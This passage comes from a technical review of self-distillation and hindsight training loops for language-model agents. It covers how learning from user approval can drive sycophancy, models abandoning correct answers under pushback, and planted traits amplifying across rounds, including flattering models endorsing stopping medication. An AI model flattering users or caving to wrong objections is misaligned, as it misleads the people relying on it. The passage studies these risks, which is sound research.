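Σ_o p(o | s) · π(y | s, o) = π(y | s) · Σ_o p(o | s, y) = π(y | s).

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible replies to y add up to 1. The teacher therefore equals the original policy on average.

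For example, suppose the support agent asks a question 40 per cent of the time and gives advice the other 60 per cent. It predicts that users will open up after 70 per cent of questions and 30 per cent of advice, or 46 per cent of the time overall. Given an open reply, the probability that the agent had asked a question is 0.28/0.46, or 61 per cent. Given a closed reply, it is 0.12/0.54, or 22 per cent. If users reply as predicted, the average of these probabilities is 0.46 × 61 + 0.54 × 22, or 40 per cent, the same as the original rate. If users instead opened up after 90 per cent of questions, the average would rise to 43 per cent. This change comes entirely from the difference between users' actual replies and the agent's predictions.

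The Hong pipeline does not meet one of these assumptions, because its forward model was a different model from the agent and had been fine-tuned on conversations between people. The forward model's replies can therefore give the agent new information, to the extent that they resemble real replies. An agent that acts as its own forward model lacks this source of information.

Real models also don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that SDPO would maximise a user's hidden reward if language models did follow it and users chose their replies according to a simple model. They acknowledge that this is an idealisation, and their own example fits it poorly. A user is much more likely to complain "I said YES or NO only" after a long answer than after a bare "YES", so applying Bayes' rule to the complaint would make the long answer *more* probable. SDPO works here because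 the prompt leads the model to treat the complaint as an instruction for a better answer.

Imagined replies can change a real model, and sometimes improve it, if the model can detect faults in its finished answers that it fails to avoid while writing. But any new preference comes from the model's own assumptions about users. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a study of agents that learn from their own reviews of past attempts, cautions that such learning can reinforce errors and biases from the original model or the feedback.

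Even with exact conditioning, reverse-KL training does not produce the plain average. If the loss is averaged over the imagined replies, the policy that minimises it is

π_new(y | s) ∝ exp(Σ_o p(o | s) · log π(y | s, o)).

This is a geometric average, which gives a message little weight if any common reply makes it look unlikely. In the example, the share of questions falls from 40 to 38 per cent, although the replies contained no information. After ten rounds it would fall to 15 per cent, if each round reached the minimum and beliefs about replies didn't change. Putting the teacher's distribution first in the KL term would give the plain average and keep the share at 40 per cent.

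SDPO's experiments used a version of the update that takes less compute and scores only the tokens in the answer the user saw. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this version agrees with the full update on average, but their proof keeps the user's reply fixed while the answer varies. When the reply depends on the answer, the two averages can differ. In the same example, the signal for whole messages averages about 0.12 for questions and 0.05 for advice, so this version would slowly make questions more common. A loop that runs on its own imagined replies can drift in either direction, depending on how its developers implement the update.

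### When users reward the wrong thing

Real users' replies contain new information, but some of it is about what users like to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people clearly preferred an AI that validated them unconditionally. A support agent that told a user her sister was entirely to blame for their quarrel might well get a warmer reply than one that asked about it.

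Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how approval and accuracy can diverge. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with the resulting assistants. In a separate factual test, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the assistant told to put accuracy before agreement ended with 81.9 per cent of answers correct. The assistant with no special instructions ended with 59.6 per cent, and the most flattering one with 8.7 per cent. Yet people rated their satisfaction with the accurate assistant at 3.76 out of 5, and with the one given no special instructions at 4.41.

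The two flattering assistants did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one on satisfaction, respect or trust. Training an agent on ratings like these would discourage it from sacrificing agreement for accuracy, but might do little to make it more flattering than ordinary models already are. The study can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of a colder tone, and a training loop might produce forms of flattery that these instructions didn't.

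GPT-4o became more flattering after an April 2025 update in which OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes in the update weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update, which had included several changes at once, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause.

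Most sycophancy may begin before models are trained on users' approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Later rounds could still increase sycophancy, because a small bias can add up over repeated training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains theoretically how optimisation amplifies a bias already in the preference data.

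For SDPO, unjustified complaints may be a bigger problem than praise. Jin, Xu and colleagues classified only 1.25 per cent of user messages in WildChat as positive feedback, about a twentieth of the share in which users retried a request with feedback. The teacher will often treat a wrong complaint as correct. Yang and colleagues measured how often models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one when a user pushed back, sometimes with invented arguments and citations. The rate was 60.5 per cent for OLMo 3 after instruction training and 63.8 per cent after preference training. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models from this family at both stages.

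A model that gives in to a user's mistaken objection misleads that one user. If the same model is the hindsight teacher, training can make it give the wrong answer to later users before anyone has objected. OpenClaw-RL has a related weakness because its judge counts it as success when a user says thanks or moves on to the next task, and treats every request for a change as a sign of failure.

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that follow-ups may encourage evasive or misleading answers, that users could deliberately steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, and that SDPO cannot distinguish harmful signals from benign ones. Hwang and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which a personalised model increasingly reinforces what its user already believes. The available measurements don't settle how serious these risks are for SDPO. Qwen3-8B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions,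 was 36.6 per cent before training and 36.5 after, but this version of the test is multiple-choice and has no user pushing for a wrong answer.

Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt so that the teacher can evaluate a complaint before acting on it. How the prompt presents the complaint may also matter. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites work by Kim and Khashabi in which a rebuttal swayed models more when it came as a follow-up message than when they evaluated both positions side by side. SDPO's prompt presents the complaint as guidance and leaves out the answer the user complained about. Showing the teacher both the answer and the complaint, and asking whether the complaint is justified, would be easy to test.

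## When the student becomes the next teacher

The most direct evidence on repeated hindsight training comes from text-based household and crafting tasks rather than open conversation. There, an agent learns from summaries of its own finished episodes, then collects new episodes and teaches the next student. The success rate can rise in the first round and fall below its starting level by the third. A simulator reports the true result of every action, so the decline can't come from the unrealistic replies that a simulated conversation partner would add.

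### How the cycle works

*ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026; not the RLHI team) studied this loop in two simulations. In ALFWorld the agent does household chores, and in TextCraft it makes Minecraft items from ingredients. Suppose the agent must put a clean cup in a cabinet, and it searches every drawer before finding the cup in the sink. The same model then reads the finished episode and writes a short summary with a plan, the critical actions and things to avoid. If the episode failed, the summary diagnoses the failure and corrects the plan.

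The privileged information is the summary, which a frozen copy of the model, the teacher, has in its prompt at every step of the recorded episode. The student's prompt contains only the task and the steps so far. The student writes a response at each step, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's, much as SDPO does when the privileged information is a user's next message. At the end of the round, which the paper calls a cycle, the student replaces the old model in every role. It attempts new tasks without summaries, summarises those attempts and teaches the next student.

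Each cycle starts with the model from the previous cycle and replaces the old episodes with new ones. Jin and colleagues ran three cycles of 30 updates each, using 960 new episodes per cycle in ALFWorld and 240 in TextCraft. They tested two versions of the loop. In Online Experiential Learning (OEL), the current student generates new responses for every update, while in their adaptation of SDPO, the model generates all its responses at the start of the cycle.

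### Success over three cycles

The larger of the two models, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, began with a success rate of 57.0 per cent on 128 ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms. The table shows its success rate (in per cent) after each cycle when it acts without summaries.

| Training method | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEL | 66.7 | 61.7 | 41.4 |
| SDPO | 66.1 | 64.1 | 49.2 |
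| EPD | 62.0 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| Imitation of successful episodes | 60.4 | 61.2 | 63.8 |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 70.8 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| SDPO with ReSAIL | 72.1 | 73.2 | 75.3 |

After one cycle, OEL improves the agent's score by almost 10 points, but two cycles later the agent scores nearly 16 points below the untrained model. In familiar rooms, the same agent's score rose from 49.5 per cent to 72.4 and 73.4, then fell to 58.3, so a developer who tested only there would still have seen a net gain.

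EPD is the method in the table closest to hindsight regeneration. The teacher reads the summary and writes a complete new response for each recorded step, and the student imitates it. This resembles a hindsight controller that rewrites turns without an imagined continuation or a judge. EPD did worst of all with the 4-billion-parameter model, which fell from 39.6 per cent before training to 18.2 after three cycles. In TextCraft, however, its success rate barely changed over three cycles.

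Imitating successful episodes, a form of rejection fine-tuning, uses no hindsight and did not collapse on these tasks. Repetition alone therefore doesn't explain the collapse in ALFWorld. But the method isn't always stable. In TextCraft, the larger model fell from 66.0 per cent after the first cycle to 58.7 after the third.

The published error bars cover only the randomness in sampling actions from a finished model, not how much the results would vary if Jin and colleagues repeated the training. With 128 tasks, the choice of tasks adds a standard error of about 4 points to each rate. That is too small to explain falls of 17 and 25 points, and OEL and SDPO ended below their first-cycle level in 11 of 12 comparisons, though some of those drops were only a point or two. The collapse is probably real, but it might come a cycle earlier or later in another training run.

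### The ability to use hindsight also declines

Jin and colleagues suspected that training damages the teacher. The training teaches the model to act well without a summary but does nothing to preserve its ability to use one, and both abilities depend on the same weights.

They tested this on the 4-billion-parameter model. The original model attempted each of the 128 unfamiliar tasks once and summarised the attempt. Every later version attempted the same tasks with and without these fixed summaries. The runs in the table used OEL with two changes to the loss, which the next part explains. They differ only in whether and when they apply a further penalty, here called retention, to keep the student near the teacher's behaviour. Ordinary retention applies the penalty when the prompt has no summary, and privileged retention applies it when the prompt has one. Each cell gives success without the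 summary, then with it.

| Cycles completed | No retention | Ordinary retention | Privileged retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.6 / 49.2 | 39.6 / 49.2 | 39.6 / 49.2 |
| 1 | 60.4 / 61.5 | 52.1 / 54.7 | 57.3 / 58.9 |
| 2 | 58.9 / 52.6 | 66.7 / 61.5 | 63.5 / 69.8 |
| 3 | 45.6 / 44.8 | 65.9 / 62.2 | 67.2 / 70.3 |

Before training, a summary raised success by almost 10 points. Without retention, this benefit nearly disappeared after one cycle. That alone would not be worrying, because a student that has learned what the summaries teach no longer needs them. But success with a summary also fell, from 61.5 to 44.8 per cent, which is worrying. By the end of the second cycle, a summary lowered the model's success, and this model was then the teacher for the third cycle.

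The test holds the summaries fixed, so it measures only how well a model uses hindsight. In the real loop, each new model also writes the summaries, and their quality may decline too.

### Two remedies

ReSAIL (Retentive and Selective Augmentation for Iterative Self-Distillation) changes which steps the student learns from and adds the privileged retention penalty.

To choose the steps, it measures how much the summary changes the teacher's predictions. Let h be the history at some step, c the summary, and z the student's response. The sensitivity of the step is

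s = average over tokens k of JSD(π_T(· | h, z_<k), π_T(· | h, c, z_<k)),

where π_T is the teacher and JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. In ALFWorld, the student learns only from the 5 per cent of steps with the highest sensitivity. In the invented support conversation, a summary saying that the advice came too early would hardly change the agent's greeting but would greatly change the turn that gave the advice, so training would concentrate there.

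Choosing the right steps matters more than having fewer of them. In a one-cycle test on the smaller model, the most sensitive 5 per cent of steps gave 57.3 per cent success in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 50.3 per cent for all steps, 45.8 per cent for a random 5 per cent, and 40.4 per cent for the least sensitive 5 per cent.

A second adjustment averages the loss within each episode before averaging across episodes, so an episode with many selected steps doesn't dominate. The retention penalty then covers all steps, selected or not:

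L_ret = average of KL(π_S(· | h, c) ‖ π_T(· | h, c)),

where π_S is the student. Both models see the summary here, so the penalty keeps the student's use of hindsight close to the teacher's. The total loss is L = L_sel + λ·L_ret, where L_sel is the loss on the selected steps and λ sets the strength of retention.

Step selection sped up learning, and privileged retention helped it last. When Jin and colleagues added only step selection to OEL, the smaller model reached 61.5 per cent after one cycle, the best first-cycle result, but fell to 37.8 by the third. Privileged retention alone gave 49.0 per cent after one cycle and 53.9 after three. The full method ended at 67.2. It would have ended at 49.7 with λ = 0.01 and at 63.3 with λ = 1, so the penalty can be too weak or too strong. In ALFWorld, the full method used about 23 per cent more computing time than OEL.

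### Does damage to the teacher explain the collapse?

The results fit this explanation only partly. Ordinary retention does not directly preserve the use of summaries, yet it ended at 65.9 per cent in deployment, against 67.2 per cent for privileged retention. Sampling noise could easily explain that 1.3-point gap. Privileged retention clearly leads only when the models receive summaries, with 70.3 per cent against 62.2 per cent.

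In the second cycle, the model with ordinary retention did worse with a summary (61.5 per cent) than without one (66.7 per cent). The same was true with no retention. The model with ordinary retention then taught the third cycle, and success stayed level, so a teacher that does worse when it reads its own hints is not enough to cause a collapse.

Another run supports this. OEL with only the averaging within episodes stayed at about 51 per cent through all three cycles, with no retention. Failed episodes often run to the limit of 30 steps, so an average over all steps gives them more weight than short successes. Averaging within episodes may have helped by reducing the influence of failures, though this is a guess.

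A simpler explanation is that each cycle changes the model too much, and almost any limit on that change helps. Both retention penalties measure distance from the model at the start of the current cycle, so they don't limit the total distance it moves across cycles. Success was still rising after three cycles of ReSAIL, but three cycles are too few to show whether the method prevents the collapse or delays it.

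A dialogue developer could adapt the fixed-summary test by running every new model on the same conversations with the same set of old hints. A drop in performance with hints would be a useful warning, although the test would have given a false alarm in the run with ordinary retention.

### Who acts during training

*Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline on web research, where an agent searches and reads pages to answer a question. Usually the student acts during training, and the teacher, which has lessons from earlier episodes in its prompt, scores the student's actions. Chen and colleagues argue that if the student has already gone off course, the teacher can only make local corrections to a bad attempt. Their proposed remedy is to let the teacher act from the beginning and train the student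 only on the teacher's successful attempts.

This also switches the direction of the KL term. Reverse KL, the usual loss, mainly penalises the student for producing outputs the teacher wouldn't. Forward KL, which puts the teacher's distribution first, penalises it for missing outputs the teacher would produce.

Chen and colleagues also compared giving the teacher the whole pool of lessons at every step with giving it a selection that a model made for the current step. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WebWalkerQA, a web research test. Its accuracy before training was 16.6 per cent.

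| Lessons in the teacher's prompt | Who acts in training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | Student | 29.0 | 22.5 | 19.9 |
| Whole pool | Teacher, successes only | 25.9 | 31.0 | 12.8 |
| Selected for each step | Student | 35.0 | 32.4 | 31.5 |
| Selected for each step | Teacher, successes only | 30.6 | 30.7 | 33.1 |

Changing the actor doesn't prevent collapse by itself. With the whole pool, the agent that learned from the teacher's successes finished below the untrained model. With selected lessons, the two arrangements finished within 2 points of each other on this test. But on GAIA, a test of general research tasks, the teacher-led version scored 33.3 and the other scored 25.6. The comparison changes the actor, the filter and the direction of KL at once, so we can't tell which of them helped.

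Selecting the lessons made a larger difference. Chen and colleagues report that after three rounds with the whole pool, the agent answered without using any tool in 63.8 per cent of cases. With selected lessons, it used a tool every time. They suggest that with the whole pool, the teacher saw advice about finishing a task when it should still have been searching. In another comparison, the student also wrote and selected the lessons. After three rounds, accuracy was 8.5 per cent with the whole pool and 30.0 per cent with selected lessons. The agent's own hindsight was therefore usable, provided that it reached the teacher at the right step and a check on the final answer filtered the attempts.

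How long the lessons helped also depended on their content. Lessons that recorded details of a particular attempt helped for one round, after which performance fell below that of the untrained model. In a sample of these lessons, 94 per cent contained names or phrases specific to the question. Lessons that stated general strategies helped for longer.

In dialogue, letting the teacher act would mean having an agent with hindsight repeat the conversation with the same person. Only a simulated partner could start the conversation over, so the remedy would bring back the forward model's errors.

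### Better results from pooled lessons

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the original paper on OEL, reports that success rose steadily over successive rounds in two small puzzle games. The model played both without being told the rules. In Frozen Lake it has to cross a grid without falling into holes, and in Sokoban it has to push a box to a target. By the third round, its responses in Frozen Lake had also shrunk to about 70 per cent of their original length.

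Dong and colleagues also compared training on the student's own responses with training on the teacher's, and got the opposite result to Chen and colleagues. Training on the student's responses gave higher success in Frozen Lake and better preserved the ability to follow instructions, as measured on an unrelated test.

The kind of hindsight probably explains much of the contrast with ReSAIL. Dong and colleagues accumulated lessons over 15 to 50 games and used them to teach the model in other games. A lesson such as "H marks a hole" is true on every map. In ReSAIL's version of OEL, the teacher reads a summary of the same episode it is scoring the student on. Dong and colleagues describe a similar variant as a simpler alternative but didn't use it in their experiments, so the collapse in ReSAIL is not a failed replication of their results.

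The model also learned much less from raw records than from extracted lessons. Its success rate in Sokoban rose from 7.5 to only 7.8 per cent after one round with complete records of earlier games in the teacher's prompt, but to 21.4 per cent after one round with lessons from those games instead. In Frozen Lake, a 1.7-billion-parameter model went from 7.3 to 31.1 per cent with lessons from its own games, but only to 22.7 per cent with lessons from a larger model's games.

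Hindsight regeneration is closer to the ReSAIL version, because the controller repairs a turn using the rest of the same conversation. A dialogue loop could instead pool lessons from many conversations, such as "people who are upset often reject advice in the first few turns", and apply them to new ones. That would lose detail about the particular user, but the deployed agent wouldn't have that detail anyway.

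### When the teacher knows too much

A teacher with hindsight can teach habits that make sense only with hindsight, a problem researchers call leakage of privileged information. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review this problem in mathematical reasoning, where the hindsight is usually a worked solution. The teacher gives higher probability to words that follow directly from the solution and lower probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", because it has nothing left to work out. The student learns to sound equally certain without knowing the answer. In one study they cite, this caused a relative drop of up to 17 per cent in the accuracy of reasoning models.

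Robert and Qader take from robotics the rule that privileged information is safe if the student could reconstruct it from what it will see when deployed. A driving program with a camera can learn from a teacher that has an exact map of the street, because the camera also shows the street, but it can't learn to imitate a teacher that reacts to something outside the camera's view.

In a support conversation, an agent mostly expresses hesitation by asking questions, so leakage would make it ask fewer. Suppose half of the users who mention a quarrel with a sister fell out over a parent's care and half over money. The teacher's input includes a summary that gives the cause. The teacher addresses the real cause 80 per cent of the time, asks about the cause 19 per cent of the time, and addresses the wrong cause 1 per cent of the time. The student's input doesn't distinguish the two groups.

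With forward KL, the optimal student copies the plain average of the two teachers. It asks 19 per cent of the time and guesses a cause 81 per cent of the time, and half of those guesses are wrong. With reverse KL, the optimal student copies the geometric average, which gives each cause a weight of √(0.80 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09 and the question a weight of 0.19. After rescaling, it asks 52 per cent of the time, because reverse KL favours the message that is reasonable whichever user the agent is facing.

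In this example, the direction Chen and colleagues recommend is more exposed to leakage. Keeping only the teacher's successes wouldn't help, because the informed teacher nearly always guesses right. General lessons avoid the problem, since they don't reveal which user is which.

### Compressing hindsight into a short diagnosis

Liu and colleagues tested how much hindsight to give the teacher in conversations between a customer-service agent and a simulated shopper. When the teacher could read a complete successful attempt at the task, success on the retail tasks fell from 27.2 to 22.5 per cent. The teacher had rewarded the student for matching that attempt even when the action made no sense at that point in the student's own conversation.

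In the HINT method, the agent reads its finished conversation and writes a short diagnosis of each turn. When the teacher scores a turn, it receives that turn's diagnosis, the immediate result and whether the task succeeded, but no later actions. Success rose to 34.9 per cent, compared with 30.4 per cent when the teacher received only the immediate result.

In one conversation, the agent invented a customer's name instead of asking for it, and the search tool returned "user not found". A teacher given only this message mainly corrected the invented name. When given the diagnosis, it corrected the decision to run the search. Across all turns in which the agent chose the wrong tool, the diagnosis raised the share of the training signal on the tool's name from 2.2 to 37.6 per cent.

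HINT tolerated many bad diagnoses. One of the researchers checked 75 by hand and found that 17 per cent were incorrect and 15 per cent had no useful content. Some cited facts that came up only later in the conversation, so compression reduces leakage but doesn't remove it. When Liu and colleagues trained the student to imitate the diagnoses' corrected actions directly, success reached only 29.1 per cent. Hindsight regeneration similarly trains on rewritten turns, but its continuation and judge give it a chance to reject bad ones.

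The experiment made a single pass through the training tasks, so it doesn't show whether the diagnoses stay useful once the student has become the next teacher. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) found that the same worked solutions in mathematics improved a model when it trained on short, direct answers but harmed it when it trained on long chains of reasoning. A dialogue agent's style changes from round to round, so a form of hindsight that helped in the first round could do harm in the third.

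### Fewer ways to succeed

Robert and Qader use "collapse" to mean a loss of variety. They cite an experiment in which self-distillation raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on a single attempt from 71.9 to 73.4 per cent, but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6 to 78.5 per cent. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve but lost rare solutions to others.

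This probably happens because the teacher usually gives a common solution as its example of a correct one, so common solutions become more common and rare ones gradually disappear. The equivalent in counselling would be an agent that comforts most people a little better but can no longer help the few who need a different approach.

Randomness in word choice is a poor test of how varied a model's approaches are. In the same experiment, the self-distilled model was less predictable word by word than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, yet it found fewer distinct solutions. A dialogue developer would have to sample many replies to the same opening and count the different approaches.

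The teacher's prompt also affects how varied the student's outputs are. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the original paper on SDPO, the teacher did programming tasks with error messages and a correct solution in its prompt. Adding the student's failed attempt raised the rate at which the teacher repeated that failure from 10 to 30 per cent. A student trained with the attempt in the teacher's prompt reached 44.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 48.3 without it, and its outputs were less varied. Showing a dialogue teacher the answer that a user complained about could therefore make it stay close to that answer.

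### How often to replace the teacher

A loop can keep its original teacher throughout, replace it with the latest student, or move it gradually toward the student. The gradual version is usually a moving average, in which each update mixes a small share of the student's weights into the teacher's.

Training does badly when the teacher is replaced so rapidly that it always equals the current student. On the programming tasks, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* reports a best accuracy of 36.1 per cent for this setup, and training eventually broke down. Best accuracy was 48.8 per cent with a frozen teacher, 49.3 with a moving-average teacher, and 50.6 with a teacher kept close to the original. These last three results are too close to rank with confidence.

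A teacher updated as a moving average of the student can still change too fast. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to compare a frozen teacher with one that moved 5 per cent of the way toward the student's weights at each update. The moving teacher led to shorter answers and a larger loss of accuracy. The paper's explanation is a feedback loop in which a more confident student makes a more confident teacher, which then makes the next student more confident still.

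In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of how recent the teacher is from the effect of how often it changes. They trained a model on mathematics and averaged its accuracy over five tests. With the 5 per cent moving-average teacher, the model scored 65.3, below the 67.4 it scored before training. With a teacher that took on the same total amount of the student's weights in one step every ten updates, it scored 71.8. It scored 71.9 with a frozen teacher and 72.9 with a teacher that was completely replaced every ten updates. The student seems to learn well from a new teacher as long as that teacher then stays fixed for a while.

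ReSAIL's loops already used this schedule, replacing the teacher completely every 30 updates, but OEL and SDPO still collapsed, so a good replacement schedule is not enough. The kind of training data may matter more. When Wang and colleagues trained on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn, SDPO with a frozen teacher raised the mathematics score from 32.7 to 56.4 per cent, then lost almost all of that gain by the end. With the 5 per cent moving average, performance collapsed to near zero after the third subject. Standard reinforcement learning with one score per answer learned more slowly but kept its gains. New rounds of dialogue with different users could cause similar forgetting.

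Repeatedly replacing the teacher with the current student can also work. *LoOPSD* (2026) rebuilt the teacher from the current student in six rounds of 200 updates each on school mathematics, and results kept improving in the later rounds. Its teacher's advantage comes from looped execution, a different way of running the same network. That advantage may be easier to renew each round than an ability to use hindsight, which training can weaken.

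Another option is to limit what the teacher decides. *H²SD* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original model as the teacher throughout. If an attempt succeeds, a check on the answer sets the direction of learning, and the teacher affects only how much each token counts. If it fails, the student learns from the teacher's full predictions. On logic puzzles and mathematics, this averaged 43.3 per cent over two models, 11.4 points above the best alternative. On one number puzzle, copying the teacher after every attempt cut a model's accuracy from 15.7 to 0.8 per cent. The method needs a reliable way to tell success from failure, which in counselling means asking the person being counselled.

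All of ReSAIL's runs replaced the teacher after each cycle, so they don't show whether keeping the original teacher would have been enough. The original teacher's ability to use hindsight could not have declined, but it solved only 49.2 per cent of the unfamiliar tasks with a summary, while the student solved 60.4 per cent without one after a single cycle. Students also overtook their teachers on the programming tasks, but a teacher's corrections may become less useful as the gap widens.

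## Whether traits strengthen when a model trains on its own output

If each round of training makes a support agent slightly more flattering or optimistic, its success rate may not show the change, because the agent can still complete its tasks. Roe and colleagues tested whether such tendencies strengthen over repeated rounds. They planted a trait in a model, trained the next model on the first one's output, and repeated the process. The result depended mainly on whether each new model learned to copy the previous model's output or to prefer it to something else.

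### Seven planted traits

The traits were superstitious optimism, a mystical and effusive tone called "bliss", sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, a tendency to give reckless advice, and pessimism about NVIDIA's shares. For each trait, Roe and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples of it. This seeded model generated the training data for round one, the resulting model generated the data for round two, and so on. They used three kinds of training.

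- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy its predecessor's answers to single questions about personal dilemmas. Each round normally restarted from the original model.
- In document training, it copied free-form documents that its predecessor had written from neutral openings, such as a headline about a science competition. Each round again restarted from the original model.
- In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it trained on pairs of answers and learned to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The latest model wrote the chosen answers, and the original model wrote the rejected ones. The main version used a warm start.

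GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait, from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if any round from the fourth onwards scored at least 15 points above the seeded model. That margin excludes most noise but misses slow drift, since a rise of two points a round adds up to only 12 points after six rounds. A run whose seeded model scores above 85 can't count as amplification, because the scale stops at 100.

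### Copying mostly preserves or weakens a trait

Most traits held steady or faded under supervised fine-tuning. With 250 or 1,000 new answers per round, bliss stayed roughly constant, and in some runs it lasted 20 rounds without growing. Traits grew only when the datasets were small. Optimism grew when the seeded model had learned from 24 examples and each round used 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples instead of 24, optimism fell to near zero by the sixth round.

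Document training gave a similar result, with amplification in only 12 of 270 runs (about 4 per cent). In the largest model, bliss and reckless advice grew with 30 documents per round but held steady or faded with 50.

Chance affects small datasets more than large ones. If 40 per cent of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a random sample of 30 has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points in a sample of 1,000. Training on a sample with an unusually high share of the trait can therefore make it more common in one round, and the next round starts from that higher level.

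Repeating the amplifying runs with fresh random numbers usually removed the effect. In one optimism setting, none of 10 repeats showed amplification, and in one sycophancy setting, 5 of 10 did. Across all the repeats that kept the same seeded model, 43 of 170 showed it. Some decline is normal when researchers repeat only their most extreme runs. Amplification recurred much more often for hopelessness than for the other traits, in 20 of 30 repeats.

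When Roe and colleagues also retrained the seeded model, only 1 of 170 repeats showed amplification. This is limited evidence against amplification. Increasing the number of hopeless examples from 14 to 16 raised the seeded model's score from about 5 to about 40, so a retrained model often failed to acquire the trait and had little to amplify.

### Preferring the latest output strengthens it

With DPO and a warm start, optimism and bliss grew in most settings, sometimes to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and reckless advice barely grew. These were the only four traits tested this way, all in one model with 4 billion parameters. The strong growth did not depend on a strong initial trait, since scores in the early rounds were close to the original model's.

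Restarting from the original model in each round mostly removed the effect. The exception was training with both a constant learning rate and a much larger dataset in each round, and even then the score stopped rising after the second round. With datasets of the usual size, a constant rate raised the scores only slightly.

A warm start alone was not enough to cause amplification. Roe and colleagues also ran document training with a warm start and found no clear amplification. In supervised fine-tuning for hopelessness, a warm start slightly changed which runs amplified the trait but not the overall pattern.

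The DPO comparison changes both the starting weights and the reference model. Both versions penalize movement away from the model that began the round, so a restart also fixes the reference. The earlier derivation for warm starts and restarts suggests that a fixed reference could limit drift by itself. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) also warns that once a biased model becomes the next reference, its bias enters the next round's objective. A run with a warm start and a fixed reference would separate the two effects.

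*DRIFT* (2025), a method that learns from real users' dissatisfaction, also uses warm starts, training each iteration from the previous checkpoint.

### Why copying and preferring differ

Let x_k be how far the log-odds of showing a trait have moved from the original model's after round *k*. A restarted model that copies its predecessor usually gets only part of the way there. If it covers a share c of the distance,

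x_{k+1} = c·x_k,

and the trait fades whenever c is below 1. More data brings c closer to 1, which fits the steady scores in the runs with large datasets.

DPO works on a difference. If p_c is the distribution of chosen answers and p_r that of rejected ones, the policy that minimises the DPO loss with unlimited data is

π_new ∝ π_ref · (p_c/p_r)^(1/β),

where π_ref is the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. Real training stops well short of this, so let m stand for the strength of the push that one round actually gives. The latest model supplies the chosen answers and the original model the rejected ones, so the difference between them is x_k. With a warm start, the push adds to a model that has already moved by x_k. With a restart, it starts from zero:

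x_{k+1} = (1 + m)·x_k with a warm start, and x_{k+1} = m·x_k with a restart.

The warm-started trait grows whenever m is above 0, and grows faster as the gap widens, while the restarted trait grows only if m is above 1. A higher learning rate or more data increases m, which may explain the exception but doesn't explain why its score soon levelled off.

Suppose the original agent flatters in 20 per cent of its replies and the seeded agent in 25 per cent. With c = 0.9 and m = 0.5, the percentages change as follows.

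| Rounds completed | Copying, restart | Preferring, restart | Preferring, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 24 | 22 | 28 |
| 3 | 24 | 21 | 40 |
| 5 | 23 | 20 | 69 |

### What happens to the text

As traits grew stronger, the writing often got worse. In one supervised run, the model reached roughly the maximum score for optimism, but its answers were mostly repeated lucky emojis. Models with amplified hopelessness repeated apologies over and over. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural safeguard, because a model that degenerates so visibly is unlikely to reach users.

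This protection is weaker under DPO. The judge's coherence scores stayed fairly high, although the average sentence became much shorter by the fourth round. One bliss model wrote a series of short, soothing statements about letting panic pass. A developer of a support agent might mistake this for a better counselling style.

Measuring variety would not have given an early warning either. Roe and colleagues estimated the model's average number of plausible next tokens, which at first rose along with optimism. It fell sharply only in three runs, all with weak penalties and larger datasets, that had also lost much of their coherence.

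Sycophancy could also grow without obvious damage. In the supervised runs, the amplified models became formulaic in their praise but remained fluent while endorsing stopping medication, maxing out credit cards and replacing surgery with essential oils.

### Biases the model already had

Two other studies found that bias grew when a model trained on its own output. Both started with a bias the model already had, whereas Roe and colleagues introduced theirs deliberately.

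*Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied political slant in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The first version of the study (2024) used 1,518 news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 continued passages from these articles, and a classifier labelled 46.8 per cent of the continuations right-leaning and 47.9 per cent centrist, leaving about 5 per cent left-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced articles raised the right-leaning share to 54.5 per cent. The share rose further when the model trained on its own continuations for ten rounds, with a warm start each time.

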